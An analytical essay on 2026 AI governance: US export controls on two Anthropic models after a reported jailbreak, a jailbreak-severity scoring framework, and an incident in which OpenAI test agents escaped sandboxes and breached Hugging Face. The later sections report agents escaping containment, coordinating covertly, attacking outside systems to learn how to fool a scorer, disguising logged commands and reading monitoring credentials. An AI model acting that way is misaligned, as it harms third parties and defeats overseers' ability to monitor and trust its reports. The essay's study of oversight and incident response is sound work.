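The law firm Ropes & Gray argues that the scheme may still bind developers in practice. Once most large developers take part, customers and officials may treat participation as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. The firm compares this with California's certification of AI vendors, which formally applies only to companies that sell to the state but can influence what other buyers expect. It also warns that trusted partners may become a privileged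 tier of companies with early access to the best models. Developers would be adapting to criteria they had no chance to comment on and might not know in advance.

The firm was making a prediction, and so far there is little direct evidence that any developer submitted a model against its will. The prediction is plausible, though. After the export controls in June, every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market, and 30 days of cooperation must seem a small burden by comparison. A licensing authority can refuse a licence, but nobody has shown that officials refused a release under the framework. The public evidence therefore doesn't support calling it a "de facto licensing regime", as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, does. But a developer that gives in to informal pressure gets neither the written reasons nor the way to appeal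 that a formal licensing system would usually provide, and the public may never learn of the pressure.

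## The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary testing order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model. Anthropic could not block only the people the restriction covered, so it switched both models off for every customer.

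Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then told senior officials in several calls that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told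 Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and both models were off within hours.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were over 100 of them, including federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It was still working out with the government which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5.

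### How export law reached a hosted model

An export control is a rule against sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. Most of these rules are public and apply to every exporter. But BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

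Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the wording in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

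The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a company in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Brazilian engineer, the law considers the design exported to Brazil, even if the engineer never leaves Texas. The law does not count US citizens or permanent residents as foreigners.

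The rule makes sense for a chip design, which the engineer can memorise or copy. It's much less clear that someone who uses a hosted model receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sees only the model's answers, never its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. It also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it.

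The letter's scope was a second difficulty. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but he restricted access much more widely, including for Canadians and Japanese people. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence worldwide.

The government also had some good arguments. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, observes that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers might count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. On this theory, if Fable 5 wrote a working attack tool for a user in Moscow, Anthropic would have exported the tool. Just Security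 similarly argues that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if it can get controlled information by asking the model. A foreign laboratory could also train its own model on millions of answers (distillation). These arguments explain why the government might want the power, but they fit Lutnick's letter poorly, because he restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.

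A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would have achieved little because the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

No court has ruled on these controls. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer and make the same untested claim.

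On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked which evaluations it had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide to restore access. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so they go through more checks than this private letter did, even though it cut off customers worldwide.

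### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Most online services would have the same problem. A payment card or an internet address indicates roughly where a customer is, but it is not reliable evidence of citizenship. A server cannot distinguish a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle from the American at the next desk, and the two may share an account. Even a passport would not always show whether a customer was eligible, because a Canadian with US permanent residence would be allowed access.

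Nationality checks are harder when the customer is a business, because Anthropic may know that a request came from a certain bank without knowing which employee typed it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that foreign employees might reach a restricted model indirectly, through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent that passes on their requests. The firm advised customers to find out which of their systems called the two models and which foreign staff used them, so part of any nationality check would fall to the customer.

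Governments have proposed identity checks before, but mainly for rented computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order removed part of the proposal's basis. A final rule would not have helped Anthropic much in June, because it would have identified the companies that rent servers, not the people who send questions to a model running on them. The Remote Access Security Act could make identifying users more urgent, since a developer that needs a licence for remote use by foreigners has to know which users are foreign.

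The partial approval of 26 June avoided this difficulty. Lutnick listed the approved organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic's own foreign staff were also exempt. The government now vetted organisations and left them to control who used the model internally, which is far easier to administer. This approach depends on those organisations keeping their accounts secure, and outsiders had already gained access to the earlier Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

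Checking individuals' nationality would have kept out ordinary foreign customers more reliably than foreign spies, because an intelligence service can recruit an American or set up a front company in Delaware. Lutnick's stated concern was military intelligence, so even a perfect nationality check would mostly have blocked people he had no reason to worry about.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the government's case most fully in public. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it cared more about keeping a consumer product on sale. Sacks described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

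Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the letter, gives a very different account. It says that the letter contained no details of the national security concern, that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were few, minor and already known.

Anthropic later tested this claim. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small model that nobody had proposed to restrict.

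This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, although all the comparisons come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because a method that works on easy tasks might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says this one did not and gave access only to routine defensive work, but neither side has published a test of the technique's limits.

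The government's evidence is harder to assess because it has published none. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon and said it followed from an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose alleged weakness was the justification for the order. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, and CAISI has not published its findings.

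Neither account explains well why the letter covered Mythos 5. That model already lacked many of Fable 5's safeguards, so its users had less need for a jailbreak. Anthropic protected it by choosing which customers could use it. A fear of foreign access would explain the restriction better, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company.

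Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. These facts make the suspicion understandable but do not establish Lutnick's motive.

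Security professionals mostly took Anthropic's side. Two days after the order, 54 of them signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) lists among the signatories Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. The signatories argued that finding insecure code is a basic function of any coding assistant, that rival models could do the same, and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous. They had relevant expertise, but many also work for companies that use or sell such tools, and they could not have seen whatever evidence the government held. William Wright of Closed Door Security, who did not sign, thought the official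 reaction suggested that the worries about jailbreaks were real, but he still considered a ban the wrong response.

### The terms on which the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. They are meant to allow harmless work, such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk requests, falls between the high-risk and harmless work. The classifiers block many of these requests too, as a safety margin to make it less likely that something dangerous gets through.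 Anthropic had set this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users had complained. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique got the model to answer requests within this margin, but not the dangerous requests.

The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though Anthropic has not said how many more. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked therefore gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

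Anthropic also relies on monitoring to catch attacks that get past the classifiers, so it requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. It admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the letter arrived, so these records should have allowed Anthropic to check whether anyone else had used the technique since the launch. It does not appear to have published the result. Thirty days may be too short for other investigations. If a company discovers in September that someone broke into its network in June, any Fable 5 prompts the intruder used will probably have been deleted.

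In return for the withdrawal of the controls, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to have its own staff work alongside the government's testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its replacement safeguards for testing, and show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also offered computing power for government research.

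Lutnick's description of the agreement is somewhat broader. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of "any malicious activity" and to work with it on releases of "future models" (The Indian Express (2026)). Reporting any malicious activity could include thousands of trivial attempts each week, but if only significant activity must be reported, Anthropic decides what is significant. The public does not know which standard the two sides apply. It is also unclear what would happen if Anthropic broke the agreement, though in approving the earlier partial return of Mythos 5, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026)).

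### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI accepted a restriction without being ordered to. On 26 June, the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and the White House had asked it to limit the release. The company called this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks, and it released the model generally in July.

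The company complied but objected to the practice. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes it as saying that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Sam Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but did not like the idea of the government picking customers.

OpenAI's case was much less disruptive than Anthropic's because no customer lost a model it was already using. But a request is harder to challenge than an order. Legion had a letter it could take to court, while a company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June and was not on the list had no decision to appeal, because formally OpenAI had chosen its own customers. Such requests can also carry considerable pressure. Asked at the July hearing how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at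 our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's executive order.

### A score for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no shared way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed a severity score when it restored Fable 5 and published a fuller draft in July. The draft uses four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it.

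In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a very similar framework (Kumari, in *Explained*). It scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical, giving the first criterion the most weight. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. As of 4 December, the industry has only a draft standard, and no government appears to have adopted it.

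In an invented example of how the scoring works, a researcher with a privileged test account finds a jailbreak that makes a model search for a certain kind of flaw in hotel booking systems. Free scanners miss most of these flaws, though a specialist could find them in a few days. The jailbreak works on many booking systems but is useless for anything else, and even a skilled user needs a dozen attempts. A month later, somebody posts it on a public forum.

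| Criterion | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | At first | After the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | One task or target | Unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of use | Experts must steer it | A novice needs little effort | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 0 | 3 |
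| Total | | | 4 | 7 |

The total rises from 4 to 7 even though the model has not changed. If free scanners later became able to find the same flaws, the capability gain would fall to 0 and the jailbreak would no longer be rated severe. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let the model find it before then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

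The score would have shown that the June dispute was about capability gain, though it would not have produced agreement. The gain was zero if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, in which case the other three criteria did not matter, and high if Sacks was right about a cyber weapon. Independent testers could have checked this by giving the same tasks to several models, as Anthropic did within weeks.

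A drawback of the moving baseline is that one developer's weak safeguards can lower the score of another developer's jailbreak, because the score compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available. In July, the research non-profit FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 for Grok 4.5, at roughly $58 to find one, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $278. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers can get the same help from a poorly protected rival for $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little danger, which is a sensible reason not to recall it. But a regulator that looked only at the score might overlook how dangerous the available tools had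 become.

### When a safeguard failure justifies a recall

A government could not reasonably recall a model over every jailbreak. Anthropic argued on 12 June that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially force developers to stop releasing frontier models, because all the safeguards in use are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* compares jailbreaks to flaws that software companies routinely patch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but later evidence supports it. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood FAR.AI's tests, had a universal jailbreak that produced help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

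The comparison with software patches is limited because a serious jailbreak of a model like Fable 5 could endanger people who don't use it, whereas a flaw in a word processor endangers its users. There would be a strong case for withdrawing the model if a broad jailbreak gave ordinary users the abilities of Mythos 5 and Anthropic could not close it within days, or if attackers were already using a narrower jailbreak against hospitals or power grids. Amazon's known findings are much less serious than either case.

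Officials did not have Anthropic's later tests on 12 June, though, and the best defence of the order is that they could not wait for them. They had a report from a credible company about one of the most capable cyber models. A hosted model is also easy to switch back on, so a mistaken suspension does less lasting damage than a mistaken decision to leave a dangerous model available. This justifies a lower standard of proof for a short pause than for a long one, but not a restriction with no end date, imposed by a letter that gave Anthropic no details to answer. The pause also harmed others, including Legion, which told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business.

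Rasser proposes stricter remedies for more severe failures. A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and closer monitoring. If a jailbreak gave attackers moderate help, the developer might have to limit access and keep more detailed logs. Temporary restrictions would follow only if users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and an emergency order only if there were an acute threat to national security. He wants Congress to create an agency that could review an urgent claim within 72 hours and impose a temporary order. The agency would then have to issue a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

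Seventy-two hours is very little time to assess a frontier model, but Rasser points out that the agency would only have to check one specific claim against tests it had run before the release. Staffing is the larger obstacle, since he estimates that CAISI, which would do the technical work, has roughly 30 people.

Days before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, provided that it relied on third-party assessment and included protection against political favouritism. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His department does not appear to have published any threshold for a future recall.

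## AI agents that entered outside systems during company tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer was involved, whereas the export controls of June 2026 dealt with customers who might misuse a model. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

### The breach of Hugging Face

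OpenAI used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how good its models were at attacking computer systems. It switched off some safeguards because it couldn't measure the skills of a model that refused the exercises. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July and then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

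Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that the two incidents were probably connected and published its first account on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

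OpenAI also invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, which studies what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate through an improvised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

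The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each exercise, and many of the exercises were impossible to solve that way. The agents soon worked out how to fake the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The researchers found that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined anyway.

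### What monitoring recorded and when people noticed

OpenAI's tools and staff had noticed parts of this behaviour well before July.

| Date | What tools or staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the board was |
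| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level control | OpenAI took the affected system offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | No alert told staff that agents were attacking Hugging Face | The attack ran its course |
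| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours |

Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring was inadequate. This is true of the days of the attack, but in May and June the tools and staff detected signals that people then handled poorly. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

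The decision on 27 June is easier to excuse than the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. Agents taking a hacking test are likely to scan networks, so an on-call engineer could reasonably have thought the alert was part of the exercise. By 7 July, responders had known for two days that agents controlled a shared system. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day.

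OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach while investigating an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

Some of the records are also less reliable than ordinary logs because agents disguised their commands. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the log showed one action while the agent carried out another. All the examples they found were small experiments aimed at the scorer, not at human reviewers. But on 19 July agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). If agents can use such credentials to tamper with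 a monitor, the developer can't rely on it.

### What the outside investigators could check

The three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, of which they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the investigation period and could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text, such as some context on how the main model was trained and used.

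The researchers could not run that model themselves. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They checked what they could by hand and found several errors.

The researchers' report is good evidence of how many agents took part and why. It can't show when OpenAI's staff should have acted, because the company's response, safeguards and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope. On those questions the public has only OpenAI's account, which the researchers did not see before publication. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it chose those advisers too.

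The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it for severe incidents. Such a requirement would remove the main weakness of the August review, in which the company under investigation decided what the investigators could ask.

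### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon disclosed their own incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta followed on 5 August, and Google disclosed test incidents in September. OpenAI kept searching its records and notified more than 100 organisations, according to Playtech's *OpenAI, somată de autoritățile din California*. The later discoveries included a breach of an Australian government portal.

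Unlike in a breakout, an agent in a misconfigured test can reach outside systems without having to defeat a barrier, as OpenAI's agents did. For example, a tester might tell an agent to break into a fictional shipping company but forget to disconnect the test machine from the internet. If a real company has a similar name, the agent might attack it while doing exactly what the tester asked. Better training of the model would only partly fix this, since the tester made the mistake.

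Outside testers make it harder to assign responsibility for a breach. Developers hire specialist companies to build exercises and run models through them, and government bodies also run tests. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving UK AISI and the testing company Irregular as separate from the July breach. When a contractor runs a test, the developer may control the model and its safeguards while the contractor controls the network around it. After a breach, the developer can blame the contractor for leaving a connection open, and the contractor can blame the developer for removing the model's safeguards.

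The most workable rule would make the developer liable to outsiders in every case and let it recover its losses from the contractor, because the victim knows about neither the contract nor the test. The developer decides to run a dangerous model with its safeguards off, and it can refuse to give the model to a tester whose network it has not inspected. A duty on the contractor may also be justified. A contractor that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake at all of them and may be the only party that sees the pattern, yet no private contract obliges it to warn the public.

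Victims have limited recourse under general law. They can sue for negligence but would need the developer's records to prove it. American computer crime law mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and intent would be hard to prove against a company that did not know about the attack for a week.

### Why rules for released models miss internal use

Most oversight of AI models begins when a developer offers a model to customers. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the July attack, so the government would have had no reason to look at it even if OpenAI had followed Executive Order 14409.

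The version of a model used inside a company may also be more dangerous than the one customers use. OpenAI reports that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Preliminary experiments suggest that a separate model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have caught most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI had neither in place during the tests. The company had long used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had focused this monitoring on agents that write code for its staff, not on research and testing.

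In an October 2026 brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh argued for covering internal use. The breach supports his argument because it harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in any test. The usual reason for exempting internal research is that its risks stay inside the laboratory, but that no longer holds once agents can reach outside systems.

Governments could regulate the conditions of testing without licensing each test. Rules could specify how strongly a developer must isolate an agent, who must be able to stop it, and how soon the developer must tell an authority about an escape. A developer could fairly object that it has to run models without safeguards to measure them, and that officials can't approve each of thousands of experiments, but these objections count much less against such rules than against licensing individual tests. Laboratories that handle dangerous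 viruses work under similar containment rules, and nobody expects a regulator to approve every experiment.

Deciding which models such rules should cover is harder. A threshold based on computing power could miss a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking, while one based on ability requires a test that may itself be dangerous. A rule could avoid some of these problems by covering any agent that a developer tests on offensive cyber tasks with its safeguards off, whatever the model's size.

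### The Senate inquiry

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry with a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September. He chairs the disaster management subcommittee of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions by 1 October and hand over records of its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).

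Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, he also complains that the outside researchers could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it. He is right that they could not query the model. His complaint about the redactions goes further than the researchers' own statement, but that statement covers only what mattered to their conclusions, and a senator may want to know more.

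A company does not have to reply to a senator's letter. Senate rules allow subcommittees to subpoena documents and witnesses, and a company that ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt. But a subcommittee cannot fine a developer or order it to change its tests. It influences developers mainly by publicizing its findings and through any legislation those findings encourage.

OpenAI responded to the inquiry by pointing to its own investigation and published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). No fuller reply has become public since the deadline, and there is no sign of a hearing or subpoena. Hawley may have little time left to issue a subpoena. AP reports that Democrats will retake Congress next year, which would normally cost him the chair. Interest in the breach is bipartisan, however. In September, Senator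 Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess OpenAI's models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has stronger tools. It disclosed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them (*Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar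 en investigación sobre la seguridad*, Infobae, 2026).

A company can petition the FTC to limit or cancel such a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and has sued companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek an order that controls the company's conduct for years and carries fines for violations.

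Consumer protection law is hard to apply to the July breach. Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not sell, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the customer version. A deception case might be easier to bring. The FTC could compare a developer's marketing with its internal records to see whether the developer told customers that it tested its models securely while its staff knew of escapes. That may be why the FTC asked for both.

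FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks. He told Reuters that the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That may be true of a misconfigured test, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July breach went to great lengths to get around their instructions. The case for liability does not depend on whether agents obey, because a company creates the risk when it sets thousands of them to work on hacking exercises. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous animal can be liable even if it escapes from a locked cage.

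The investigation also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. The FTC could ask the researchers about things they saw but could not publish, which could help it get around OpenAI's control of the August report. Including METR might also make outside experts more reluctant to take on such work.

By early November the FTC had brought no case against either company and had not announced a date for the testimony. Anthropic, which filed to go public on the day the FTC demanded testimony, warned investors that the investigation might lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Ferguson also co-chairs a presidential task force that has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The task force itself may have little power over a company that reports late, but Ferguson could still put pressure on the company as chairman of the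 FTC.

States are also investigating OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later issued an investigative subpoena. He argues that developers have a legal and moral duty to ensure their products do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing, but his office has not found that OpenAI broke the law.

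### What the companies offered

OpenAI's most concrete promise is to widen its monitoring. The software that reads its models' reasoning now also covers the training and testing of frontier models, and OpenAI aims to extend it to every use in which a model has access to tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools that can halt tests across the company, and some members of Congress want to make this capability mandatory.

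The 30-minute rule would probably have stopped the test of 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also claims that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It designed the improvements knowing what the attack looked like, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different one. An outsider could check the claim by running the system on the July transcripts, mixed with harmless ones to count false alarms, but only with OpenAI's permission.

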